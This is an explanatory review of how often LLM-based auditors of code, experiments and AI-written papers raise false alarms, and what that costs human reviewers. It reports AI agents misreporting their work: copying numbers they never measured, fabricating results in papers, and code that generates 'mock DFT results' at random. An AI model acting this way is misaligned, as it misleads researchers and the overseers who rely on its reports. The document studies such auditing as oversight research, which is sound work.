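# False alarms from automated code and experiment auditors, and the burden on human reviewers

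## What an automated audit reports and what counts as a false alarm

An automated auditor is a program that reads code, logs, data or results and reports suspected errors to a person. Programmers have used such tools for decades for static analysis, which means checking code for errors without running it. The newer auditors are large language models, and much of what they read comes from other language models that write experiment code, run it and draft a paper about the results with little human help. Some of the errors these auditors report do not exist. Others are real but do not matter, or fall outside what the auditor was told to look for. Someone has to spend time on each of these reports. The number of false alarms depends on the auditor and, to a surprising degree, on which of these reports are counted as false alarms.

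### The path of an audit

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, divide the work of an "AI scientist" system into four stages: forming a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. A run produces the paper, the code and logs of every step. Luo and colleagues gave these to a language model with rules for detecting one fault, such as data leakage (test data getting into the training data). In this simplest form of audit, the model gave one yes-or-no verdict per project and explained its answer.

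*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a protocol for continuous auditing in which one model, the generator, commits each increment of research work to a version-controlled repository. Scripts first check things such as file formats, units and whether sources are given for each result. A model from a different vendor then reads the committed files against a rulebook written by a person. It returns a list of suspected errors, each graded BLOCKER (an objective defect) or ADVISORY (a matter of judgement). Ordinary code then determines the verdict. A failed script check blocks the work regardless of what the model finds, and a BLOCKER from the model normally sends the work back to the generator for revision. If any BLOCKERs remain after three rounds, the default limit, the work goes to a person. That person can also dispute a finding by giving reasons, and the auditor then reviews it once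 more and either withdraws or upholds it.

Anthropic's *Code Review*, a commercial service for ordinary software, comments on proposed code changes but does not approve or block them. Several agents read a change in parallel, and a further step tests their candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour. The findings that pass appear as comments beside the relevant lines, labelled Important, Nit or Pre-existing. The reviewer, meaning the person who receives the findings and decides what to do about them, therefore sees everything the service posts, whereas CrossAudit interrupts its reviewer only for escalations. In either case, someone eventually opens a finding and has to check it, forward it to whoever can fix the work, or dismiss it.

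### Two meanings of "20% false positives"

In an invented example, an AI system runs 100 experiments, 10 of which contain an error. An auditor reads all 100 and flags 26 as having something wrong.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of audited items that contain an error, here 10 in 100. Recall is the share of real errors that the auditor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 26, or about 31%. An auditor with a false-positive rate of 20% can therefore be wrong in more than two thirds of its flags, because sound items far outnumber faulty ones.

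Someone might describe a different auditor as having "20% false positives" and mean that 20% of its flags are wrong. If this auditor also catches 8 of the 10 errors, it raises 10 flags, 2 of them false. Its false-positive rate is then 2 in 90, about 2%, and the reviewer opens 10 reports instead of 26.

Both usages are common. Luo and colleagues report that their auditor, when given logs and code, flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested the CrossAudit auditor on programs for scientific problems and found that a single reading flagged 19.8% of the programs that passed their tests. *Deploying Static Analysis* (2022) puts the false positives of static analysis tools at "very roughly, 20%". It doesn't give a denominator, but it is discussing people who work through lists of reported defects, so the figure is most naturally read as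 a share of findings, whereas Dong's 19.8% is a share of passing programs.

A false-positive rate also means little without the recall, since an auditor that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. In Dong's test, the false-positive rate was 19.8% and the recall was 61.7%. Such a pair is called an operating point, and it applies only to the prompt, flagging threshold and number of readings used in the test.

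### Items and findings

The table counts experiments, but a reviewer reads findings, and one experiment can have several. Dong and Chen ran a small trial on 30 synthetic increments, 10 of them clean. One auditor, built on a GPT model, blocked all 10 clean increments and produced 26 blocking findings on them. Its false-positive rate was 100% when counted by increment, while those 26 findings were 23% of the 113 it produced in the whole trial. The increment count shows the problem more clearly here, because the auditor blocked all 30 increments and its verdicts therefore did not distinguish faulty increments from clean ones. The finding count gives a better idea of how much a reviewer has to read.

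Repeated findings complicate the count further. Dong and Chen also followed a variant of their system through 21 audit cycles in a computational-chemistry project. The auditor raised findings 39 times, but only 23 were distinct, and ten of those came back in later cycles. The faster a reviewer recognises a repeat, the closer their load is to 23 findings rather than 39.

An auditor can also be right to flag an item but give the wrong reason. Dong planted 25 fabricated results, each with the same wrong number in the log, the results file and the report. The auditor flagged 23. For 21 of them, at least one finding correctly described the fault, but the other two flags rested on wrong calculations. Item-level scoring counts all 23 as correct, though a reviewer who followed up the two wrong explanations would not have found the problems they described.

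The false alarm rate also depends on the rule that turns findings into a flag. Dong's usual rule flags an item when any finding is a BLOCKER. Under that rule, one of the models in the study, reading general-purpose code eight times, flagged 3.3% of the programs that passed their tests. When Dong rescored the same readings so that any finding counted, the figure was 34.0%. The larger figure is the relevant one for a team whose reviewers read advisory comments as well as blockers.

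### Four kinds of unwelcome finding

The simplest kind of false alarm is a finding that is factually wrong. In Dong's tests, an auditor reported a syntax error that did not exist. Another model, reading small data tables, reported incorrect row or field counts, or missing columns or truncations that were not there, on at least 48 of 140 clean tables. A reviewer can often refute such a finding quickly by opening the file.

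A finding can also be true and harmless. For *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (2007), Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues manually reviewed 379 warnings from the tool FindBugs on Sun's Java 6 code. They attributed only 5 to bad analysis. Another 160 described real oddities with little or no effect on what the program did, 176 seemed to have some functional impact, and 38 were serious. One harmless warning concerned a comparison that could never be true. The comparison was a real mistake, but fixing it would not have changed the program's behavior, because a second comparison beside it already caught every value the programmer cared about.

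Ayewah and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed answer on whether those 160 harmless warnings count as false positives. The false positive rate is 1% if only bad analysis counts and 44% if the harmless warnings count too. Their paper also cites an earlier one that counted a warning as false unless the developer believed it could cause significant misbehaviour. By roughly that standard, only the 38 serious warnings count as true positives, and the rate rises to 90%. The classification is open to some dispute, since Pugh co-created FindBugs and the paper grants that other reviewers would classify slightly differently, but no plausible reclassification would close the gap between these rates. The pattern is not limited to FindBugs. According to *Deploying Static Analysis*, technically correct defects of little interest usually outnumber warnings that are wrong.

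Other findings are true but outside the audit's scope. Anthropic labels a bug "Pre-existing" if it was in the codebase before the change under review. The scope is often less clear than that, and the person who commissions the audit may define it badly. Each of Dong's scientific programs carried out one step of a longer problem, but the instructions at first opened with the whole problem, and some of the auditor's objections were, accurately, that the program did not solve all of it. When Dong rewrote the instructions around the single step and left the programs unchanged, the flag rate on test-passing programs fell from 68.7% to 36.0% over eight readings. Recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%, so the rewrite may have removed some real catches along with the irrelevant complaints.

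The most awkward findings are those that the evidence given can't settle. CrossAudit's rulebook treats missing evidence as a finding rather than a pass. This is a sensible rule for science, but the resulting findings may turn out to be real problems or false alarms once the evidence arrives. All four of the CrossAudit auditor's flags on Dong's clean data tables were requests for fuller column descriptions. An auditor with too little evidence can also do little better than guess. The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested flagged 47.0% of faulty projects and 44.3% of sound ones when it had only the finished paper.

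Sometimes the rule itself is incomplete. The 26 blocking findings in Dong and Chen's trial came largely from a rule that required "each numeric entry" to carry a unit and a source. The clean files included some convergence figures with units but no sources. One auditor applied the rule literally, while the other followed its evident purpose and raised no blocking findings. Dong and Chen judged many of the 26 to be valid readings of an ambiguous rule, though they did not record that judgement for each finding. They afterwards set out to narrow the rule.

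A false alarm is a flag or finding where there is no error of the kind the audit is meant to find. A factually wrong finding always qualifies, and so does a true finding outside the audit's scope. A harmless defect qualifies only if the instructions exclude minor defects, and an unsettled finding can't be classified until somebody supplies the missing information. Applying the definition also requires knowing which items are sound, and test-makers get this wrong. In Dong's study of reported results, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 items that Dong had built as clean. On a closer reading, 8 of the 12 flags pointed to real defects accidentally introduced during construction, such as a unit label that contradicted the code's own documentation, and the other 4 were the auditor's mistakes. A model did that closer reading and no person checked it, so the split is provisional, but the apparent false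 alarm rate of 16% may be three times the actual rate.

### The effective false positive

Google calls a finding an "effective false positive" if the developer took no positive action after seeing it, even if the finding was correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* justifies this definition on the grounds that developers decide whether a tool is worth their attention, and they react to a confusing or trivial warning just as they react to a wrong one.

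The definition has two odd consequences. First, a wrong warning does not count against the tool if it prompts a useful edit. For example, one of Google's checks flags calls to a hash table's *contains* method, which searches the table's values, because the programmer may have meant to search its keys. If the programmer did mean the values, the warning is mistaken. But switching to the equivalent method *containsValue* makes the code clearer, and if the developer is happy to make that change, Google records no false positive. Second, a correct warning counts as an effective false positive if the developer did not understand it and left the bug in place.

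As a measure of burden, this is hard to improve on. It needs no answer key, so it suits a working codebase, where nobody knows the true number of bugs. Like precision, it is a share of findings. Google's limit of 10% for checks shown during code review applies to what the tool reports, not to sound code. It is a much weaker measure of accuracy, because it relies on the developer's good judgement. Dong and Chen point out that a false blocker, silently obeyed, damages the science as surely as a missed error does. In a log of actions, the resulting edit looks much like a repair. In their own chemistry project, the generator closed 20 of the 23 findings with a fix that a later audit accepted, which they call evidence of closure and not independent ground truth.

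### What the reviewer can do

A person reviews the results at the end because the auditor both raises false alarms and misses real problems, and its output does not show where it has done either. Some questions also depend on information that is not in the files, such as what a rule was for or whether a small discrepancy matters to the project. Dong and Chen leave writing the rules and making the final decision on escalated disputes to a human, whose time they describe as the truly scarce resource in the system.

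A reviewer can check the auditor's verdict, ignore it, or accept it without checking. In the example of 100 experiments, a reviewer who checks every flag investigates 26 experiments to confirm 8 errors, and still misses the 2 that the auditor passed. A reviewer who ignores the reports does no work but leaves all 10 errors in place. Accepting every verdict unchecked takes almost as little work at first, but it sends 18 sound experiments back for unnecessary repairs, which may introduce new errors into working code.

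## Measured false-alarm rates on research code, results and data

Automated auditors tested on research work have had false-positive rates from 0.5% to 69%. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in what each auditor had to look for, what it had to read, and how the test-maker decided which items were sound, so the rates mean little without those details.

### Scientific code

The highest rate comes from Dong's study of scientific code. It uses SciCode, a benchmark of 80 research problems from 16 subfields, split into 338 steps. Each step calls for one function and comes with numeric tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every step three times. Dong called a program correct if it passed the tests and defective if it failed them or timed out, and dropped any step that no attempt passed. This left 81 defective programs and 374 correct ones, from which Dong drew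 150 at random.

The main auditor was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the default in CrossAudit. It received the task, the scientific background and the code, but none of the tests. It audited each program eight times, and a single BLOCKER in any audit flagged the program.

The rewritten instructions discussed earlier cut the auditor's flags on correct programs from 68.7% to 36.0%, but also cut its recall from 87.7% to 72.8%. The rewrite named the step's function as the deliverable, moved the wider problem to the end as context, and exempted functions from earlier steps. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which mattered most. The drop in flags on correct programs is well established, at 32.7 points with a 95% interval of 22 to 43. The drop in recall is less certain, with an interval of 3 to 29 points, and a second test that treats programs from the same problem as one unit gave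 p = 0.0625.

On the rewritten task, a single reading gave 61.7% recall and 19.8% false positives. Seven more readings added 11 points of recall but also 16 points of false positives. After all eight, the auditor had flagged 59 defective programs and 54 correct ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had written all the programs, also audited them. Over eight readings of the rewritten task, it flagged 18.0% of the correct programs, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's rate for a single reading. But it caught only about 26% of the defective programs, while GPT-5.6 Terra caught 61.7%, a difference that the false-positive rates alone would not show.

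All of these figures are based on the assumption that the scientists' tests are correct, but the tests have flaws. In a sample of 20 flags on programs that passed the tests, some pointed to real differences between the code and the instructions, some to contradictions within SciCode's instructions, and some to differences that the tests were too weak to detect. Dong did not establish how many of the 20 were right. Some tests also reject correct solutions because their tolerances are too tight, according to an expert audit that Dong cites, *SciCode-Verified* by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026). The 36.0% is therefore a rate of disagreement with the tests. Some of those flags were justified, and some flags that Dong counted as catches may have been false alarms.

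### Reported results, and what counts as clean

For the second study, Dong turned 74 of the correct programs into small packages, each with the program, its inputs, a script to run it, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. Every package had a clean version and a faulty one. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, results file and log did not all match, for example because two digits in the report were swapped. The other 25 were the consistent fabrications described earlier, with the same wrong number in all three files.

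A script that traces each reported number to its source caught all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 fabrications, and it flagged no clean package. GPT-5.6 Terra, with four readings, flagged 23 of the fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 1, where the report gave 1000. The model's own recall on the 49 disagreements is unknown because its prompt included the script's findings.

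The auditor flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages, eight of them for the accidental defects mentioned earlier. In nine clean packages, the report stated that the program had run on the inputs in a particular file, but the inputs were written into the function call. The auditor flagged seven of the nine for this. Four packages labelled a result as dimensionless although the code's documentation gave it a unit. The auditor flagged two of those, one of which was also among the seven. The other four flags were mistaken, about 5% of the 74 packages.

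Dong had taken care with the 74 clean packages, all of which had passed the tracing script and reproduced both their reported numbers and their logs before the auditor read them. An earlier pilot had exposed a larger mistake. No file in the packages performed the run that the report described, so the auditor correctly blocked them, and Dong added the missing script.

Test-makers tend to call an item "clean" if nobody planted a fault in it. But an auditor with a general rulebook also checks the prose, labels and documentation, and a false statement in any of them is a legitimate finding. A test-maker who hasn't checked the items to the same standard will count correct findings as false alarms. Dong addresses this by reading every flag on a clean item, as the study's registered plan required.

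This helps, but it corrects only the false-alarm count, not the count of misses. Two packages with the false statement about inputs and two with the wrong unit label drew no flag for those errors. By the auditor's standard these are misses, but the published recall leaves them out. Anyone rereading a flag also sees the auditor's argument, which may make them more likely to agree with it. In the study of scientific code, Dong checked only a sample of the flags on correct programs, so the 36.0% may contain more errors of this kind.

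### Data tables

Dong's third study used four published tables, on concrete strength, aerofoil noise, power-plant output and superconductors. Dong took 280 samples of 120 rows each from these tables. Each sample came with a data card giving the meaning and unit of every column. Half the samples contained a planted fault, with 20 samples for each of seven kinds of fault.

Over four readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65 of the 140 faulty samples (46.4%) and 4 of the 140 clean ones (2.9%). Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the same 140 clean samples (48%). Both models had the same items, rulebook and number of readings, so most of this gap must come from the models, although Dong accessed them through different software.

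GPT-5.6 Terra had a low false-positive rate but missed many faults. It caught none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled part of the target column. Finding either fault requires comparing many rows. It did better when a single row was physically absurd. For example, it flagged a mean radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms as impossible because their radii differed by up to 135 picometres. Dong had converted the mean to ångströms.

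A validation script written from the data cards did better overall, catching 92 of the 140 faulty samples and flagging no clean ones. It was weak on mixed units and swapped columns. The auditor flagged 20 faulty samples that the script missed, 18 of them for the right reason, so together they caught 112.

Dong is one independent researcher, and models made every rating in the paper, with the agent that designed the studies serving as one of the raters. Dong registered the hypotheses and stopping rules in advance and reports the hypotheses that failed, which makes selective reporting less likely, but no person has judged whether the findings were right. The packages and tables were small enough for a model to read whole, and a single model wrote all the code. Dong accepts that the studies of results and data do not show that a model auditor would work at a larger scale. The false-positive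 rate could be higher or lower on a real research repository.

### Audits checked by people

The lowest false-positive rate comes from a test with human judges. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, had coding agents rerun machine-learning experiments from 36 published papers and report the numbers they obtained. An agent can cut corners here, for instance by copying a number from the paper. The auditor looked for five specific violations:

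- copying a value without measuring it
- replacing the measurement with a different one
- altering a quantity that goes into the formula
- choosing what to report after seeing the values
- computing the wrong statistic

The auditor could inspect the code, logs, output files and timestamps. One model, the Finder, had to cite specific evidence for each suspected violation, and a second, the Refuter, then tried to refute the finding. If the evidence remained contested, the case went to a panel, and anything still uncertain counted as a pass.

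Two people then checked 409 tasks from eight randomly chosen papers under two conditions. The agents had started from the original code in one and from a cleaned-up version with instructions in the other. The checkers judged 39 of the 818 outcomes invalid. One auditor, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 31 of the 39 invalid outcomes and 4 of the 779 valid ones, for 79.5% recall, a 0.5% false-positive rate and 88.6% precision. The other, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, also flagged 4 valid outcomes but caught only 24 of the 39 invalid ones, for 61.5% recall and 85.7% precision.

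This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Nobody planted the faults, under 5% of the outcomes were invalid, and the reviewers also examined the outcomes that neither auditor had flagged. But each auditor's false-alarm rate is based on only four false alarms. If the outcomes were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 1.3%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because tasks from one paper often share scripts and logs. The reviewers could also use the auditors' explanations to decide what to check, though not as evidence, and this may have biased their labels towards the auditors.

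The two auditors also disagreed in the full benchmark. When Claude Opus 5 reran experiments from the original code, 961 of its results matched the reference values. Codex invalidated 43 of these, while the Claude auditor, running the same model that had done the work, invalidated none. Of Claude Sonnet 5's 838 matching results, Codex invalidated 51 and the Claude auditor invalidated 4. The human sample suggests that Claude misses more violations, but it covers only eight of the 36 papers. Most of the disputed flags may have had no human check, and some could be false alarms by Codex.

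In *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, people also checked the flagged claims, but not those that passed. FabScore breaks an AI-written paper into claims, mostly individual numbers from tables and text, and a coding agent compares each one with the code, running the code where necessary. A claim can be labelled verified, unverifiable, or fabricated in its data, experiment or result. "Fabricated" means that the paper and the code disagree, whatever the reason.

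Six AI researchers reviewed the flagged claims in 30 papers, with two reviewing each claim. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications reported by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (98.6% precision) and 270 of the 337 reported by Codex with GPT-5.4 (80.1%). In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, the reviewers thought the evidence was insufficient to decide either way.

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for its precision. They did not measure recall, since finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too long. Codex had 270 confirmed flags, so the 30 papers contained at least that many fabricated claims, provided the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way. Claude Code found 142, so its recall was at most about 53%. Using Codex instead would have given reviewers 128 more real fabrications and 65 more false alarms, which for many purposes would be a good trade.

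The 98.6% precision may also not hold for papers with fewer fabricated claims. Across all 144 papers in the study, FabScore classed 21.2% of the claims as fabricated, but the rate varied from 53.6% for one AI research system to 0.4% for another, FARS. The FARS rate amounts to about five flags among 1,352 claims, so two false alarms would cut precision on its papers to 60%.

### Altered claims in a research record

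In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor with a complete record of the research could find false claims in a report. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, saves every query, analysis and code version as it works. They took 50 claims from its project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

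With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the average F1 score was 0.965. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it does not give the number of false alarms directly, but it does limit how many there could have been. Half the claims were altered, so this score implies at most about two false alarms among the 25 sound claims, or roughly 7%, even if the auditor found all 25 altered ones. Recall must have been at least about 93%.

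When the auditor had only the report, without the research record, its F1 fell to 0.268. This was worse than flagging all 50 claims, which would have scored 0.667 because half of them were false.

The organisation of the record also affected the scores, which were lower when Queen and colleagues ran the same test on two other research agents with less organised records. One altered report gave the coverage of an astronomical band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught the change, because the summary they found merely pointed to another file with the true value. Another alteration removed a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

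Each altered claim contradicted something in the record, so the auditor could succeed by checking claims against the record. Queen and colleagues note that their test does not measure scientific correctness. If the original analysis was wrong and the report described it faithfully, an auditor could accept the claim and still get a perfect score.

### Broad questions and thin evidence

Luo and colleagues also found that their auditor barely distinguished faulty projects from sound ones when it had only the finished paper. Adding logs and code lowered its false-positive rate from 44.3% to 30.0% and, according to Dong's summary of the study, made it far better at detecting the faults. Changing a threshold alone does not improve both recall and the false-positive rate.

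Still, 30.0% is a high rate for an auditor looking for one named fault at a time. A narrow question and a full record are evidently not enough to bring false alarms down to the level in ReproBridge. Luo and colleagues' test used an older model as the auditor, and no second model tried to refute its verdict. The two tests differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the gap.

Dong also cites *The Replication Trap* by Chelate and Heuer (2026), in which language models reviewed scripts for statistical analyses. The models caught nearly all the planted flaws but also flagged between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

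Precision is lowest on the broadest task, finding errors in scientific manuscripts. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark for this task. According to Dong, no model exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision on errors serious enough for an erratum. At 6.1% precision, a reviewer would check about 16 findings for each recorded error. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors.

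SPOT's figures date from May 2025 and are best read as historical, because the 2026 studies tested much newer models. The measured precision may also have understated the true precision even then. Published manuscripts can contain errors that nobody has recorded, and if the scoring counts every finding outside the known list as wrong, it counts the discovery of these errors as false alarms. Dong's clean items have the same problem, but manuscripts are far harder to certify as clean.

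*SciCoQA* by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) concerns mismatches between a paper and its code. Dong reports that the best models found 46.7% of the real mismatches. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a reviewer would also receive.

### Which comparisons are safe

The table covers the six tests that Dong, Wang, Chen, Queen and their colleagues report in enough detail. The results are for GPT-5.6 Terra on the first three tests (with the rewritten task for scientific code), Codex on the reproduced experiments, and Claude Code on claims in AI-written papers. The figures for altered claims are the limits implied by the F1 score.

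| Test | What the auditor looks for | Evidence | Faults | Share faulty | Recall | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code | Any blocking defect | Task and code | Natural | 35% | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reported results | Any blocking defect | Code, log, results, report | Planted | 50% | 92% of consistent fabrications | 16%, or 5% after rereading |
| Data tables | Any blocking defect | 120 rows and a data card | Planted | 50% | 46.4% | 2.9% |
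| Reproduced experiments | Five listed violations | Full record of the run | Natural | 5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Claims in AI-written papers | Mismatch between a claim and the code | Paper, code, new runs | Natural | About 21% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Altered claims | Claims that the record contradicts | Full research record | Planted | 50% | At least 93% | At most 7% |

The false-alarm rates of 36.0% for scientific code and 0.5% for reproduced experiments can't be compared directly, because the audits were set up differently. The code auditor could object to anything, had no record of a run, and had eight chances to raise a blocker. The experiment auditor looked for five violations, had to cite evidence for each, and passed anything that remained uncertain. The audits were also checked against different sources of truth. SciCode used tests, which can reject a correct program or accept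 a wrong one, while two people examined the execution records for ReproBridge.

Precision carries over to other datasets even less well, because it depends on the share of faulty items. For the data tables, 65 of the auditor's 69 flags fell on faulty samples, a precision of 94%. If only 5% of the samples had been faulty and the auditor's other rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 46%. The same calculation gives about 10% for scientific code. Wang and colleagues measured their 88.6% with about 5% of outcomes invalid, which is more impressive than the 94%. It may even be more impressive than the 98.6% that Chen and colleagues measured, because they had many more fabrications to find.

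Recall on planted faults is a poor guide to recall on natural ones. In Dong's experiments with general-purpose code, the same auditor flagged 90 of 92 planted defects but only 33 of 110 natural ones. This contrast exaggerates the effect of planting, because the natural defects came from different problems and had already gone undetected in a round of visible tests. Even so, the high recall for altered claims and consistent fabrications may not hold for natural mistakes.

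Comparisons within a single test are safer. Dong's rewritten task reduced false positives on the same programs. When Queen and colleagues took the research record away from the same auditor, its score fell sharply, and Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect with logs and code. These results are good evidence that a well-defined task and access to the research record reduce errors. Wang and colleagues do not report ReproBridge's false-positive rate without the Refuter, so it is unknown how much this second check contributes to the 0.5% rate.

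## Why language models report errors that are not there

An auditor can cause a false alarm by misreading a file or relying on outdated facts. The people who set up the audit can also cause one by leaving out a file, describing the task vaguely or writing a prompt that assumes there is a fault. A better model should make fewer mistakes of its own, but it can't make up for missing information.

### A public set of code audits

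Agents4Science was a conference in October 2025 at which AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. It received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The organisers published audits of the submitted code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the audits of submissions 157, 197, 284 and 295, while the audit of submission 213 does not name its auditor. Five audits are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they quote enough code for readers to check some of the claims.

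Some of the findings are serious and appear to be correct. Submission 295 reported new catalysts, supposedly validated with density functional theory (DFT), a standard method for calculating the properties of materials. The code quoted in Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) generates the formation energies and band gaps at random, under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration". Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on 54 of the conference's submissions and found at least one fabrication, which they define as a mismatch between paper and code, in 70.4% of them. An auditor that flagged most submissions would therefore often have been right that a submission had problems, even if some of its individual findings were false.

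The organisers gave readers little help in interpreting the audits. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* list describes each one only as the "result of an agentic audit on the submitted codebase". Bianchi and colleagues describe automated checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, but do not mention the code audits. It is also unclear whether the audits affected any decisions. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) scheduled decisions for October 5, nine days before the date on the audits of submissions 284 and 295. Yet one team writes in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* that its accepted paper passed "correctness checks and a code audit". The conference had no rebuttal stage, according to Agents4Science's *AI Capabilities*, so authors could not formally answer a false finding.

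### Outdated knowledge

Submission 284 presented BadScientist, a system that writes fabricated papers to test whether AI reviewers notice the fabrication (*BadScientist*, 2025). Its configuration file named the OpenAI models gpt-5, gpt-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on the submission stated that none of the four existed in OpenAI's public API "as of January 2025" and rated the problem critical.

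All four models were available when the authors submitted the paper. *Scicode Tool Calling Agent*, a results page from a Princeton benchmark project, dates o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to April 2025 and GPT-5 to August 2025, and the submission deadline was September 15. The conference also used GPT-5 as one of its three AI reviewers.

A language model's built-in knowledge ends with its training data, so anything released later is unfamiliar to it. The auditor treated unfamiliar releases as non-existent. The header of its report has the correct date, October 14, 2025, but the auditor reasoned as if it were January 2025. Similarly, the audit of submission 157 is dated October 2024, although it discusses code changes from July and August 2025.

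The mistake about the models also affected other findings. The auditor cited the model names as a reason the code was unlikely to reproduce the results, and again as an inconsistency in the paper. It rated some empty API-key fields as a high-impact problem partly because of the names, and it advised reviewers to ask the authors whether the names were typos. A reviewer could easily mistake these for separate problems, though a single search would have settled all of them.

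Outdated knowledge does not always cause a false alarm. The audit of submission 213 mentions that the paper used "ChatGPT-5" but does not flag the model as possibly nonexistent.

### Misread code and bad inferences

Submission 213 trained a small three-layer neural network to choose between investments in office buildings by estimating the value of each possible action. To find the best action, the evaluation code should pass the current state through all three layers, but it multiplies the state by the weights of the last layer alone. The auditor found this bug, which is real. But in Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for the submission, the auditor concluded that the code computes wrong values and that the published results may therefore misrepresent what the network learned.

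The auditor's own figures contradict its claim that the submitted code produced wrong evaluation results. The last layer expects 64 inputs but the state has 14, so the multiplication is impossible and the program would stop with an error before producing any results. A reviewer who believed the auditor would look for distorted numbers in the paper, when it would be more useful to ask which code produced them.

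The audit of submission 295 contains two bad inferences alongside its sound findings. One is that the pipeline "was never actually executed during development". The auditor inferred this because the main script imports NumPy, a numerical library, at the end, in a block that Python runs only when someone launches the file directly. But Python looks up the library's name only when a function uses it, and by then a directly launched script has already imported it. The code would fail only if another program loaded the file and called the function. According to the comment beside it, the import was added for the mock results, so someone may well have run the script, hit the error and fixed it.

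The auditor also argued that values with 16 decimal places looked like placeholder data. Python normally writes floating-point numbers at about that length, whether they come from a simulation or a random number generator, so the number of digits isn't evidence either way. The auditor used both arguments to support a conclusion for which the random number generator is much better evidence, so a reviewer who refuted them would still be wrong to dismiss the whole audit.

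Misreading can also hide errors. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 compares the paper's settings with the code twice. It lists the paper's value for one threshold as 0.3 the first time and 0.45 the second, and marks both as matching the code. Unless the paper gives both values, one of these matches is wrong.

### Evidence that the auditor did not have

The first red flag in the audit of submission 284 was that the files contained no experimental results. According to a note in the results folder, all of the results were in a linked online repository. The auditor read the note, but its list of reviewed files does not include the repository. It was right that the results could not be verified from the submitted files alone. But it also stated that no code existed to calculate the paper's statistics, when that code might have been in the repository too.

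*AppliedScientist* (2026), a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews, prompts a model to check whether a review has invented facts about the paper. The model labels a factual claim "verified" if the paper supports it and, confusingly, "unverified" if the paper contradicts it. If the paper does neither, perhaps because a table was lost when the file was converted to text, the model labels the claim "unverifiable", which carries no penalty. The model must quote the contradiction before using "unverified", and is warned that failing to find something is not a contradiction.

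The same distinction would suit code audits, where missing evidence is common. Chen and colleagues' auditor classed 28.8% of 6,978 claims in AI-written papers as unverifiable. But an auditor may not use the extra label when it should. In their test, Codex could label claims "insufficient evidence", yet most of its false alarms were still claims for which the human reviewers thought the evidence was insufficient.

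### Prompts that expect a fault

The wording of a prompt can make an auditor much stricter. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 short Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. The model saw the task description and one of the programs, and had to decide without running any code whether the program met the description.

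The prompt had three versions. The first asked only for yes or no, the second also asked for a short explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. Jin and Chen call a rejected correct program a false negative, so their false-negative rate is the auditor's false-positive rate. The table gives this rate, in percent, for the two larger benchmarks.

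| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
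| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 |

Even with the simplest prompt, which asked only for a verdict, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Asking for an explanation too roughly doubled that rate for GPT-4o but lowered it for Mistral on all three benchmarks. Asking for both an explanation and a fix raised the rate above the verdict-only level for every model on every benchmark. Gemini's increase is doubtful, because Jin and Chen report results for the same prompt in a later experiment, where Gemini's rates are slightly below its verdict-only rates. The other four models show the increase both times.

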